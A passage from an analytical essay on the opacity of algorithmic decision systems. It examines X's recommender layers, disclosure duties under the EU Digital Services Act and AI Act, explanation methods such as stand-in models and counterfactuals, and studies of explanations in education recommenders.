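Herrera and Calderón assume the opposite, that some opacity will remain whatever people choose. In their framework, LoBOX, opacity is accidental when it comes from poor interfaces, thin documentation or secrecy, and "per se" when it comes from the complexity of a model. They sort opacity by cause, whereas Koskinen sorts it by whether anyone can remove it.

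LoBOX has three stages:

1. Reduce accidental opacity, with clearer interfaces and documentation.
2. Limit how people use whatever is still opaque, for example by stating where the model is valid and approximating how it reaches its decisions.
3. Where understanding runs out, rely on institutions such as outside audits, appeals and people who can overrule the system.

If a problem appears later, the developers return to an earlier stage. In one illustration, a hospital looks for abnormalities in chest X-rays with a model that nobody can interpret. The hospital restricts what the model may do on its own, records each diagnostic decision, and lets patients ask for a human expert.

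The order is sensible, but the distinction between the first two stages is less firm than it looks. Herrera and Calderón associate accidental opacity with the opacity of training, although Stein and Raidl give reasons to think that some of that opacity is irreducible. Herrera and Calderón also treat a model's internal states as the core of per se opacity, but interpretability researchers have already made some of those states understandable.

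Companies also have an incentive to declare their opacity irreducible, because they then have to manage it but not remove it. A bank that chooses a neural network over a list of rules turns avoidable opacity into per se opacity. "Transparency-by-design", which Herrera and Calderón include in the first stage, should therefore mean asking whether a simpler model would do.

Cofone and Strandburg (2026) address the incentives in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*. In economics, a principal delegates a task to an agent, who usually knows more about the work and may use that knowledge to serve their own interests. *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021) gives examples with prediction models, such as a financial regulator who worries that lenders use models that underestimate credit risk so they can borrow more.

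If secrecy can hide this kind of behaviour, an agent's claim that secrecy is necessary should not count for much. Cofone and Strandburg propose that courts and regulators look at how outcomes and errors are distributed. Large disparities between social groups, or a system that errs much more in one direction than the other, would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, and the organisation would bear the burden of rebutting it. Certain minimum disclosures would apply in any case, and more sensitive information could go only to particular audiences or be released in stages.

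The presumption has to be rebuttable because disparities can arise without any hidden rule. Suppose a court's software labels people high risk or low risk. In each of two groups, 60% of the people labelled high risk are later arrested again, as are 20% of those labelled low risk. Each label therefore corresponds to the same rearrest rate in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People labelled high risk | 500 | 250 |
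| People labelled low risk | 500 | 750 |
| People not arrested again | 600 | 700 |
| Of these, people labelled high risk | 200 | 100 |
| Share wrongly labelled high risk | 33% | 14% |

The people in group A who stay out of trouble are more than twice as likely to have been given the wrong label, only because more of the group is arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica found this kind of disparity in COMPAS. Kroll notes that it follows mathematically from differing arrest rates and the requirement that scores mean the same for everyone. The finding still matters because black defendants bore more of the errors. A disparity is a good reason to ask for more information, but it does not by itself show that someone is hiding something.

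The proposal works well for opaque models, because an organisation can count outcomes and errors without knowing how the model produced them. It helps less with systems that make few decisions, where chance alone can create large differences. It also depends on someone finding the errors. UnitedHealth's reversal rate came from the few patients who appealed, so a regulator would also need someone to review a random sample of the denials that patients did not appeal.

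### Reasons to keep some things closed

Some secrecy protects people other than the company. A hospital that published the records behind its diagnostic model would expose its patients. Publishing error rates for large groups avoids this, but a table that divides people by village, age and illness may have cells with only one person. The hospital can combine small cells before publishing the table, and an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement can examine the full records.

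Security is a narrower reason for secrecy. If a bank announced that it did not check card payments below a certain amount, thieves would keep their payments below it. The bank can keep the amount secret and still tell its regulator how much fraud it misses and how many honest customers it blocks. The regulator can also ask what an attacker would gain from a specific disclosure, which is sometimes nothing. Revealing how the NSA produced its seeds did not make the curves easier to attack, and it removed a reason to distrust them.

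## A recommender system, layer by layer

A recommendation in a social media feed depends on trained models, hand-written rules and company decisions, so it mixes opacity from complexity with opacity from human choices. X is a good example because, as Engadget notes, it is the only major social network that has published parts of its recommendation code. The description X (2026) released with its code in May sets out the main steps.

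Suppose a person who follows a few knife-makers opens the app and sees, near the top, a stranger's post about repairing clocks.

### From the viewer's history to a shortlist

The software starts by fetching data about the viewer. According to X, this includes the posts they have liked, replied to and shared, the accounts and topics they follow, their IP address, and the posts they have already been shown. Most viewers don't know which of their actions the software uses. This opacity comes from a choice about what to tell them, and publishing a plain-language list of the data removes most of it.

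It is harder to know what the data reveal when combined. *Regulating high-reach AI* (Söderlund, Engström and colleagues, 2024) points out that a platform can link behaviour on its site with location, purchases and browsing history, which may reveal personality traits the user never meant to share. A user cannot tell from a list of inputs what a model can infer from them, and the company may not know either.

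Next, the software draws up a shortlist. It takes recent posts by followed accounts from one store. To find posts by strangers, one part of a trained model turns the viewer's history into a list of numbers, called a vector, and another part turns each post into a vector of the same length. The software multiplies the two vectors number by number, adds up the results, and keeps the posts with the highest totals. The clock post made the shortlist because its vector was a good match for the viewer's.

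Users probably know less about the shortlist than about any other layer. Someone who sees the clock post can wonder why it is there, but users don't know which posts were left out. An author whose post just missed the cut-off sees only a low view count, and may conclude that people found the post dull. Engineers chose the cut-off and could publish it, but the match depends on learned numbers, so even they may be unable to say in words why one post matched and another did not.

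### A worked score

The matching calculation is easy to do by hand with two numbers per vector. Suppose the viewer's vector is (0.9, 0.2), item A's is (0.8, 0.1) and item B's is (0.1, 0.9).

Score of A = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

Score of B = 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.27

A comes first by a wide margin. But if the company has a hidden rule that triples B's score, perhaps to promote a new format, B scores 0.81 and moves to the top.

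The viewer sees only that B is above A. They would see the same order if there were no rule and their vector were (0.2, 0.9), which gives A 0.25 and B 0.83. So they can't tell whether the company is promoting B or the model has estimated that they like it. Some rules would not change the order, such as multiplying B's score by 2.5, which gives 0.675 and leaves B in second place.

The rule is opaque to the viewer because the company has chosen not to publish it. Its engineers can read the rule, and publishing one line, "multiply B's score by 3", would reveal it to everyone else.

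No published line would name the two dimensions, because training set the numbers and nobody decided what they should measure. With all six numbers, the viewer could check the sums but would not learn what 0.9 stands for. There may not even be a fact about this. Suppose someone replaces every pair (a, b) with ((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2):

| | Original vector | New vector | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewer | (0.9, 0.2) | (0.78, 0.49) | |
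| Item A | (0.8, 0.1) | (0.64, 0.49) | 0.74 |
| Item B | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.71, −0.57) | 0.27 |

Both sets of vectors give the same scores. But B's second number was by far the highest before and is now the lowest, so a name that suited the second dimension before would no longer suit it.

People can still describe such numbers indirectly. *Defining a Lingua Franca to Open the Black Box* (Hess and Paz, 2017) does this for a system that Hess and Paz run, which recommends science projects to school students. Each student answers 26 questions about their interests with "yes", "sometimes" or "no". For each of about 1,200 projects, the system stores 78 numbers, one for each possible answer to each question. Each number has a definition, and the designers could trace any calculation, but they often could not learn what they wanted to know that way.

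They therefore defined concepts as sets of projects. "Aeronautical engineer", for example, is the set of projects that involve an aeronautical engineer's work. Pooling the records of those projects gives the concept its own 78 numbers. The system can then suggest careers or fields that might interest a student, as well as projects.

Hess and Paz compared 109 careers defined this way with the same careers entered as separate items. For 1,000 typical users, the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. The concepts clearly capture something about the careers, but only roughly, partly because the system had little data on the separately entered careers. Opacity from complexity can be remedied here, but this takes research rather than disclosure.

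### What the score rewards

X uses vector matching for the shortlist. To rank the posts on it, a trained network estimates the probability that the viewer will take each of fifteen actions, including liking, replying, sharing, blocking the author and reporting the post. The software then combines the estimates:

score = sum of (weight × probability) over all the actions

Actions such as blocking have negative weights. The network's estimates are hard for anyone to explain, as are those of other large trained models. The weights are a short list of numbers, but they determine what the feed rewards.

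X published its working weights in August 2026. Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that copying a post's link counts 40 times as much as liking it. Suppose the viewer has a 4% chance of liking the clock post and a 0.5% chance of copying its link. For a joke, the chances are 10% and 0.1%. If a like has a weight of 1, the clock post scores 0.04 + 0.20 = 0.24 and the joke scores 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.14. The clock post ranks higher, although the viewer is two and a half times as likely to like the joke. If the two actions counted equally, the joke would rank higher, with 0.101 to the clock post's 0.045.

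A viewer who knows only that X predicts their reactions could not work out which post would come first. Even a viewer who knows the published weight could not tell from it why X chose 40. X may think that people copy links to posts they find valuable, or it may want the visitors that those links bring. Söderlund and colleagues cite interviews about news recommendations in China in which the motives for personalising the news were traffic, engagement and advertising revenue. The motive behind a weight is a relevant element for anyone who asks whose aim the feed serves, and only the people who set the weight can supply it.

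The network is designed to score each post independently of the others on the shortlist, so removing the joke would not change its estimates for the clock post. This makes the scores easier to study, because someone with access to the network could test one post at a time, as with payroll settings that do not interact.

### Rules and the final order

Hand-written rules apply before and after the network makes its estimates. Beforehand, the software removes duplicates, posts the viewer has already seen, posts with muted words, and posts by blocked authors. Afterwards, it lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author and adjusts the scores of posts by strangers. The factor of 0.75 that Bekavac and Mayer found in an earlier version would reduce the clock post's score from 0.24 to 0.18. The software then sorts the posts by score, keeps the top ones, and removes any that are deleted, violent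 or spam. A separate module places the advertisements.

The rule about repeated authors brings back some of the interaction between posts that the network's design avoids, because the clock post's final position can depend on how many other posts its author has on the shortlist.

Programmers can read all these rules once they have the code, so their opacity to outsiders is accidental. But a company's summary can give the wrong impression of how many there are. X wrote in May that it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics", which a reader might have taken to mean that almost nothing was left for people to adjust. According to Antipov, the fuller code released in August revealed bonuses for new authors and measures against a monotonous feed.

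A rule like this can be well-meant. In the science-project recommender, the most popular projects were over a thousand times as likely to attract interest as the least popular, so popularity could outweigh a student's answers. Hess and Paz gave popularity less weight than was statistically warranted because they wanted students to discover projects they might not have thought of. A student could not work this out from a list of suggestions, though one sentence would be enough to explain it.

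The final sort is the clearest step because it puts the post with the highest score first. The viewer sees the order but not the scores, so they can't tell whether the clock post came first by a wide or narrow margin. The company could show them the scores.

### The viewer's reaction

Whatever the viewer does next becomes part of their history and affects later recommendations. At this stage, a hidden rule can change the learned numbers.

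Suppose that every time the viewer watches item B, the software moves their vector a tenth of the way towards B's. The hidden rule keeps B at the top, and the viewer watches whatever is at the top.

| Times the viewer has watched B | Score of A | Score of B without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

After six viewings, B would come first even if the company deleted the rule. Anyone who read the code after the deletion would find nothing suspicious, and the viewer's data would show a real habit of watching B. To find out how much the rule had contributed, someone would need records of what the software had shown and why. They could then recalculate the order without the rule, but they would still have to guess what the viewer would have watched instead.

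X's software updates its estimates in a more complicated way, but they do depend on the viewer's past actions. *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More* (LampLighter, 2026) describes a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* which found that X's algorithm learns what people hate and shows them more of it. One possible reason is that the list of predicted actions has a single entry for replies, so an angry reply may count in a post's favour just as a friendly one does.

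This layer is opaque to viewers, who can't easily separate their own taste from the effects of the feed. It may also be opaque to the company unless the company runs experiments. Söderlund and colleagues note that individual users cannot observe large-scale effects on society. Studying those effects requires data about many users, which the platform holds.

### What X's releases revealed

X has published its ranking code several times, and each release has removed some of the opacity that came from choice.

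| Release | What readers could newly find out | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | How much likes, replies and other reactions counted | The trained models and the data |
| January 2026 | The steps of the new system | The working weights and the trained model |
| May 2026 | How a small trained model ranks posts, and how X places advertisements | The working weights and the full-sized model |
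| August 2026 | The working weights, the filters and the labels that limit a post's visibility | Proof that X runs the published code |

In 2023, NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics reported that a reply was worth 27 retweets, and a reply that the author answered was worth 75. The Knight First Amendment Institute noted that negative feedback also had a high weight, so users could improve their feeds by marking posts they did not want. The disclosure was useful because people could act on it. But Fortune (2023) pointed out that the release did not define the machine-learning models the ranking relied on.

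Published weights also go out of date. The Knight First Amendment Institute warned that platforms change them frequently, and the file of weights had already changed once by then. Elon Musk, X's owner, promised in 2023 to keep that year's code up to date, but Social Media Today complained in January 2026 that X had not done so. On 10 January, ten days before the new code came out, Musk promised that X would repeat the release every four weeks, with notes on what had changed, according to PPC Land. The update that X describes is dated 15 May, more than sixteen weeks after the January release.

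The May release included a small trained model that anyone could run. Researchers could use it to learn how the ranking works in general, but the full-sized model might order the same posts differently.

The August release made the published code 10 to 15 times as long, according to a report that Slashdot quotes. Pensler, in *Auf GitHub*, adds that people can run some parts, including the ranking system, outside X. Programmers could now answer many questions about X's rules, but the weights may also help people game the ranking. Copying links is an obvious way to do this if it takes a second and counts as much as 40 likes.

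X also introduced a tool called "Under the Hood", which shows users the labels that may limit the visibility of their account or posts. Hutchinson (2026), in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*, quotes the company's hope that people will be able to check whether X is holding back their posts, judge whether the system is fair, and find out "why they see particular content". The tool is better at showing people whether their posts are held back than at explaining what they see. It requires at least ten posts in the past month, so someone who only reads cannot use it. In August it supplied mostly aggregate statistics in raw data files, according to Begeek's *Les shadowbans de X deviennent plus visibles, sans vraiment devenir plus clairs* (2026). X has since improved the tool. In September it added notices about legal restrictions, according to Washenko's *X now tells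 users when local laws have reduced their posts' visibility* (2026).

Publishing code does not prove that a company uses it. Musk seemed to recognise this in July. According to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026), he promised to publish all of X's code after a security review and to invite outside reviewers to check that the running system matched it. Pensler mentions that some unnamed researchers saw the ranking code before the August release. An early look is useful, but it does not show whether the code matches what runs on X's servers.

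### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires some disclosure. Its definition of a recommender system, which Söderlund and colleagues quote, covers any "fully or partially automated" system that a platform uses to suggest information or to determine its order or prominence. The definition therefore covers a hand-written rule that triples B's score as well as the trained model.

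Platforms must disclose the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. A platform that mentioned viewing history but left out a rule that often determined which item came first would probably not comply. But platforms don't have to disclose exact weights. A platform can say it considers likes and copied links without saying that one counts 40 times as much as the other, though that ratio is most of what a curious user would want to know.

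Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including X, TikTok, YouTube and Facebook, must also offer, for each recommender, at least one option that does not rely on profiling the user. A common option is to show posts from followed accounts in chronological order. People who choose it get a feed that does not depend on their learned vector, though the vector itself remains unreadable.

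These platforms must also give researchers access to data. Researchers who meet certain conditions can study information that is already public on the platform, and those a national regulator has vetted can request internal data to investigate risks to society. This remedy suits the feedback layer, whose effects appear only across many users. Requests for internal data became possible on 29 October 2025, when the European Commission's detailed rules took effect. The first full year of access was 2026, so researchers have had little time to apply, obtain the data and publish their findings.

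In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for breaching the older duty by obstructing researchers' access to public data. X published its new code the following month, for reasons that TechCrunch's *X open sources its algorithm while facing a transparency fine* described as unclear. The code does not replace the missing access, because it does not contain the posts and reactions that researchers want to study. Söderlund and colleagues argue that the law's effect will depend on how the oversight bodies apply it, and X's case supports their argument.

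### Did the recommender need to be opaque?

All these measures start from a system that somebody has already chosen to build in an opaque way. *What's more important when developing math recommender systems* (Dai, Flanagan and Ogata, 2026) looks at that choice by comparing three ways of estimating whether a school student will solve a mathematics quiz, so that a system can recommend quizzes of suitable difficulty.

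The readable model uses concepts such as "inequality" and "parabola", which software picks out from the text of each quiz. It estimates a student's grasp of each concept from their results on quizzes that involve it, then uses those estimates to predict their chance of success on a new quiz. In one example, the model estimated a student's understanding at 0.28 for inequalities and 0.18 for parabolas, so it gave them a 20% chance of success on a quiz that needed both. If a student has not tried any quiz on a concept, the model ignores that concept.

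The black-box model uses matrix factorisation, which scores a quiz much as the worked example scored items A and B. It learns five unnamed numbers for each student and five for each quiz. The combined model first estimates a student's grasp of the named concepts they have tried, then uses matrix factorisation to estimate their grasp of the rest. Dai and colleagues also tested versions of the black-box and combined models with added terms for a student's general ability and a quiz's general difficulty.

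The data came from 270 first-year students at a Japanese high school, who made 27,431 attempts at 1,919 quizzes over a school year. More than 95% of the possible student-quiz pairs had no result. Dai and colleagues set aside a fifth of the known results and tested how well each model predicted them.

| Model | AUC (higher is better) | RMSE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | 0.639 | 0.508 |
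| Combined | 0.688 | 0.478 |
| Combined, with ability and difficulty | 0.692 | 0.464 |
| Black box | 0.772 | 0.419 |
| Black box, with ability and difficulty | 0.799 | 0.381 |

AUC measures how well a model ranks results. It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen success a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. RMSE is a kind of average error that counts large errors more heavily. A program that always answered "50%" could not have an RMSE above 0.5, so the readable model's percentages were worse than that, although it had some ability to rank results.

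The best black box was clearly more accurate than the readable model, so its opacity came with a benefit. The best combined model closed only about a third of the AUC gap between them.

But the experiment does not show that the benefit required opacity. The readable model was a weak comparison because its software could only find concepts that appeared in the text, and Dai and colleagues suspect that this limited the combined model too. A teacher could list the concepts for each quiz instead, and the model would be just as readable.

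The comparison also omits an obvious alternative, a model that uses only a student's general ability and a quiz's difficulty. If a student usually solves 70% of quizzes and a quiz is 10 percentage points harder than average, such a model might estimate a 60% chance of success, which anyone can follow. Adding ability and difficulty raised the black box's AUC from 0.772 to 0.799, so they seem to carry useful information, but nobody tested how well they predict without the unnamed numbers. Earlier research gives some reason to try. Dai and colleagues cite work by Gervet and colleagues, who found that deep networks predicted students' answers better than logistic regression, a much simpler method, on only some datasets.

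The black box was also small. It held five numbers for each student and each quiz, 10,945 in total, and a student could check the main part of any prediction with five multiplications. Nobody knew what the five numbers meant, but Dai and colleagues did not seriously try to find out. They could have looked at which quizzes had the highest values for each number, or defined concepts as sets of quizzes, the way Hess and Paz did with science projects.

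They also showed explanations of the three models to 18 university graduates and analysed 12 of the responses. The explanation of the black box referred to "factor 1 and factor 2" and stated that the system could not identify what these were. The participants still rated it easier to understand than the readable model, perhaps because its explanation was shorter and left out the difficult parts. But they found the readable model more useful for learning mathematics and were more willing to use it. Two of the 12 asked what the factors were so that they could judge the choice of quiz. The results are weak evidence about schoolchildren, because the participants were a small group of graduates looking at invented quiz histories.

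Whether the extra accuracy is worth the opacity depends on how much harm a mistake does. The best black box puts about 20 in 100 pairs of results in the wrong order, compared with 36 for the readable model. For a student, a mistake may just mean a quiz that is too easy or too hard, and being told "you have had trouble with parabolas" might help more than a better-chosen exercise with no explanation. Dai and colleagues did not measure learning, so it is unclear which model would have helped the students learn more.

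## What an explanation can and cannot do about each kind of opacity

The graduates who read about "factor 1 and factor 2" received a correct account of the quiz recommender, but it did not help the two who wanted to judge the choice of quiz. An explanation has to supply the element relevant to the question someone is asking. Zednik borrows four such questions from David Marr's work on explanation in cognitive science: what a system does, why it does it, how it does it, and where in the system this happens. In the loan example, the teller asks what, the applicant and the regulator mostly ask why, and the engineer asks how and where.

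A useful explanation also has to suit the source of the opacity. Four kinds are common:

| Explanation | Opacity it can reduce | Example | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of a fact or rule | Secrecy, poor documentation | "We multiply this item's score by 3" | Nobody knows the fact, or it is a list of a billion parameters |
| Account of how this type of system works | Lack of background knowledge | "The app learns from what you finish watching" | The question is about one particular decision |
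| Statement of what would have changed the outcome | Complexity or secrecy, for someone who wants a different result | "With £4,000 more income, you would have got the loan" | The person cannot make the change, or wants to know whether the rule is fair |
| Simpler stand-in model | Complexity, for someone who wants an overview | "It mostly goes by income and debts" | The stand-in and the original disagree |

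The wrong kind of explanation can leave a person worse informed than before. Suppose a company has secretly tripled item B's score, and a viewer asks why B is at the top of their feed. "We learn from what you watch" is true of the system in general, but it would lead the viewer to think the model predicted they would like B. The viewer needs to be told about the rule that triples B's score.

Disclosure can also fail if the system is a trained model. In *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, Bram Vaassen imagines a rejected job applicant who learns that their application activated node 64879508, which activated one node and inhibited another. This explanation may be true, but the applicant can't use it.

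People can find out what would have changed a model's output without reading the model. The bank can alter one entry in an application, run the software again and see whether the decision changes. This works for a short secret formula and for a network that nobody can follow. It may also let the bank help an applicant without publishing the formula, although Vaassen expects companies to argue that even this would reveal trade secrets.

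### When the stand-in disagrees with the original

To build a stand-in, engineers run the original model on many cases, record its decisions, and train a small, readable model to reproduce them. They then measure its fidelity, the share of cases in which the two models agree.

Suppose the original model accepts 80 of 100 loan applicants and rejects 20, and the stand-in agrees with it in 90 cases. That sounds good, but all ten mismatches could be among the rejected applicants:

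| | Stand-in accepts | Stand-in rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Original accepts | 80 | 0 |
| Original rejects | 10 | 10 |

The stand-in is right for only half of the rejected applicants, who are the most likely to want an explanation. If the other half asked why the bank had turned them down, an explanation based on the stand-in would give reasons for accepting them.

The 90% figure is also less impressive than it looks, because a stand-in that accepted everybody would agree with the original in 80 cases and explain nothing. Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff (2025), in *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education*, describe a similar problem with accuracy. Their imaginary school warning system correctly predicts whether a student will pass a physics exam for 930 of 1,000 students, but it identifies only 30 of the 50 who fail. A program that predicted a pass for everyone would be correct for 950 students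 and identify none of those who fail.

It therefore makes sense to report fidelity separately for accepted and rejected applicants. But even perfect fidelity would not show that the two models use the same criteria. Suppose the original rejects people from two postcodes, and everyone in the data who lives there has a low income. A stand-in that used only income could match every decision. An applicant who relied on it might get a better-paid job and still be rejected.

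Some methods explain a single decision by approximating the software with a simple formula. They make many slightly altered copies of one application, run the software on each, and fit the formula to the results. This can catch the postcode error, because altering the income would not change the decision. But the formula holds only for applications similar to the original, so it may not apply to the applicant's neighbour.

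### Can a partial explanation be good enough?

Koskinen doubts that post-hoc explanations show how a system reached its result. A stand-in is a separate program, so someone who reads it learns how the stand-in works. Vaassen discusses a related worry of Cynthia Rudin's, that these explanations have to leave out details to be understandable, and that these details may be the ones that mattered.

Vaassen replies that every explanation leaves out a great deal. A hiring committee may tell a candidate that their references were unconvincing, but it never describes what happened in its members' brains. If people rejected every explanation of an algorithm that might omit something crucial, they would hold algorithms to a far higher standard than anything else. He thinks people should judge a method by whether it reliably gives the right explanations where they use it. He regards this as an open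 empirical question that researchers have to investigate case by case.

This reply is useful to someone who wants to know what to do next. If the bank says that £4,000 more income would have been enough, it can check by running the model with the higher income. If the result changes, the advice is correct for that model, even if nobody can follow the calculation. The same kind of reply does not help Koskinen's scientist, who wants to cite the criteria behind a classification as evidence. The scientist could learn that one change would have altered the result and still not know all the criteria, or whether they were good ones.

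### Evidence that connects the model to the world

In *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan argues that people often look for understanding in the wrong place. She compares two image classifiers that are about equally opaque. Esteva and colleagues built one to distinguish melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles. Wang and Kosinski built the other to guess people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces, and wanted it to support a hormonal theory of how sexual orientation arises.

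Doctors already have a lot of evidence that a mole's appearance is a guide to whether it is cancerous, so the melanoma model can add to what they understand. The connection between face shape and sexual orientation is scientifically controversial, so even an accurate classifier does little to explain where sexual orientation comes from. Since the two models are similarly opaque, Sullivan concludes that the difference must come from the evidence connecting each model to the world. She calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty". She also requires more evidence when a false conclusion could do more harm. This applies to the face classifier, since people have used the idea that faces reveal character to justify racism and eugenics.

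If she is right, people can tolerate some essential opacity. They can learn from a melanoma model without following its arithmetic, provided that other research supports the features it relies on. A record of reliable outputs is not enough, because a model can be accurate for reasons unrelated to the question.

*How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem* (Sullivan 2022) describes a good test of the view. Medical researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that a hospital could treat low-risk patients at home. The most accurate model was an opaque neural network. But a readable model trained on the same data had learned that patients with asthma had a very low risk of death. This was true of the data because doctors had sent those patients straight to intensive care, but sending them home could have killed them. The researchers inferred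 that the network had probably learned the same pattern, so they did not use it.

The fault was in the link, as Sullivan says. The data showed how patients fared after hospital treatment, and the hospital wanted to know how they would fare without it. But the researchers noticed this because they could read one of the models. Testing the network on more patients from the same hospital would not have revealed the problem, because the asthma patients among them would also have received intensive care.

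The melanoma model could have a similar hidden fault. Suppose dermatologists tended to photograph suspicious moles next to a ruler. The medical evidence about moles would be just as strong, but the model might be responding to the ruler.

So the link matters, but people need to know something about the model's inner workings to tell which link to check. Sullivan accepts this and thinks people need to know the high-level features a model relies on. She treats checking whether explanations extracted from the model are faithful to how it works as a separate, "internal" problem. She tolerates opacity only in the details below those high-level features.

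### Knowing how to change the outcome

Vaassen starts from the person a decision affects. He imagines GOV-1, a program that uses a questionnaire to select candidates for all government jobs. It chooses better than any human team or rival program, it is fair, and rejected applicants can ask for a separate review. But nobody knows how it weighs the answers. A student who wants a government job cannot tell whether to aim for high grades or spend a year abroad, or whether it was a mistake to leave the student union for an extra maths course.

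The student can't plan their life, which Vaassen calls a threat to their autonomy, even though they have no complaint about accuracy or fairness. To remove this threat, they need to know which changes to an application reliably change the result. They don't need to know the parameters, and they can ignore tiny effects, such as a username without numerals that improves the chances of a few unusual candidates by 0.02%. Vaassen's view, like Sullivan's, makes some essential opacity tolerable, because people can discover reliable patterns by testing inputs and outputs.

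It is a sensible standard, but it is harder to meet than it looks. Suppose a bank adds up points as follows and accepts anyone with at least 45:

points = income in thousands of pounds + 5 × years in current job − 6 if born abroad

An applicant born abroad who earns £32,000 and has been in the same job for three years gets 32 + 15 − 6 = 41 points. Three different statements about them are true:

- With £4,000 more income, they would have been accepted (45 points).
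- With one more year in the job, they would have been accepted (46 points).
- If they had been born in the country, they would have been accepted (47 points).

A bank that gave only the first statement would be telling the truth while hiding discrimination. The applicant can act on the statement about income, but the one about birthplace would help them contest the decision. Vaassen reports a related objection from Rudin, that a program cannot determine which change is smallest for a given person. One applicant may find it easier to earn more, and another to move house. Vaassen therefore wants people to receive a range of realistic options, but leaves open whether this is practical.

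Interactions cause problems here too, as they did in the payroll program. Suppose another bank accepts only people who earn at least £30,000 and owe no more than £10,000. An applicant earns £25,000 and owes £12,000. If the bank's software tests one change at a time, it will report that neither a higher income nor a smaller debt alone would have changed the decision, although the applicant needs both.

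Updates can also make such advice useless. A student might spend three years earning the qualifications GOV-1 favours, but the government could retrain it in that time.

An explanation can show someone how to get a different result and still be unacceptable. Sullivan compares a doctor and a judge who both rely on a model that uses postcodes. The doctor can reasonably recommend cancer screening because the patient lives on an old toxic-waste site. If the judge refuses parole because many people in the prisoner's neighbourhood reoffend, the prisoner can fairly object that the decision should depend on what they themselves would do. Knowing that a different address would have changed the decision doesn't answer this objection.

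### What happened when learners received explanations

These arguments depend on people reading explanations and learning from them, but a company may not care whether they do. Sullivan points out that if Amazon shows "people who bought this also bought" to increase trust or sales, it can measure success without checking whether the message is faithful to the model. In education, researchers can at least check whether explanations help students learn.

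*Beyond recommendation acceptance* (Dai, Takami and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment at a Japanese high school with a recommender based on named mathematical concepts. The recommender used the same general approach as the readable quiz model in the Japanese comparison of three models. Its explanations came from its own calculations rather than from a separate model whose results could differ from the recommender's.

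The 276 students, aged 15 to 16, were in seven classes. The researchers randomly chose three classes to receive recommendations with explanations and four to receive recommendations alone. During a short holiday, students were supposed to solve 20 assigned quizzes and 10 recommended ones. The explanations showed a student's estimated mastery of each concept, the difficulty of each recommended quiz, and how much solving it would raise their mastery.

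Only 158 students took both the earlier and later school tests and opened the recommender, so the main results are about them.

| | Without explanations | With explanations | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in test score relative to other students (standard deviations) | −0.13 | +0.13 | 0.048 |
| Quizzes answered | 27.1 | 28.1 | 0.38 |
| "I understood why the quizzes were recommended" (out of 5; 69 students) | 3.17 | 3.54 | 0.10 |

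A p-value of 0.048 means that if explanations had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large in the expected direction about 5% of the time. A test that also allowed for the explanations doing harm would give about 10%. The calculation treats the students as independent, but the researchers assigned whole classes, so one good teacher could account for some of the difference. The two school tests also covered different topics. The result is weak but encouraging evidence that the explanations improved learning.

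It is even less clear that the explanations made the recommender less opaque. Students who saw them were not significantly more likely to say they understood the recommendations. Among weaker students, those who viewed more recommendations tended to improve more. Dai and colleagues suggest that the explanations helped students track their progress. If so, the most useful part of the explanations may have been the information about the student, which a teacher could have provided without a recommender.

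Dai, Takami and colleagues had already reported on what appears to be the same experiment in *Investigation on Practical Effects of the Explanation* (2022). On average, students with explanations clicked on 26% of the recommendations they saw, compared with 15% for the others. The later report used slightly different rules for which data to include and found 17.5% and 12.6%, which was not a significant difference. The students with explanations clicked on fewer recommendations overall (an average of 7.2, against 9.0), but they had also seen fewer. The effect on clicks therefore seems to depend a lot on how it is measured.

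*Designing Visual Explanations and Learner Controls to Engage Adolescents* (Ooge, Vanneste and colleagues, 2025) reports four small studies in Belgium. The researchers showed designs for an exercise recommender to 12 adolescents and to teachers and other education professionals, and revised the designs after each round.

One design explained why the software had recommended an exercise. It showed every exercise as a dot on a line, in order of difficulty, with a label at the student's current level. The recommended exercises were close to the label. Another design, a "what-if" chart, showed how the student's level would rise if they solved the exercises correctly.

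Six adolescents tried both designs while thinking aloud. All six found the dots confusing at first. Five came to understand that the recommendations depended on their level and earlier results. The sixth thought the dots were other students, and concluded that the software worked by comparing students with one another. Many recommenders work that way, so the guess was sensible but wrong. The student left with a false belief that they might not have formed without the explanation.

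Teachers also doubted that students needed to know why the software had chosen an exercise they had to do anyway. But the teachers wanted the "why" chart for themselves, to monitor students, find badly graded exercises and talk to parents. Ooge and colleagues dropped that chart from the student version and connected the what-if chart to a slider for choosing the difficulty. Five of the six younger students who tried the new version liked this combination best.

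This fits Vaassen's view that people value knowing what their actions will lead to. It also supports Zednik's point, since teachers and students wanted different things from the same recommender. But the studies did not measure learning. They also compared a crowded chart with a simple one, so students might have liked a clearer "why" explanation. The what-if chart showed only the best case, so a student who kept making mistakes would not make the progress it showed and might stop trusting the chart.

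### The right to an explanation in the EU AI Act

When Vaassen wrote in 2022, the draft of the European Union's AI Act would have required organisations to tell affected people little more than that they had used AI. Article 86 of the final Act also lets people ask an organisation to explain some decisions it bases on the output of a high-risk AI system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and cover the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision.

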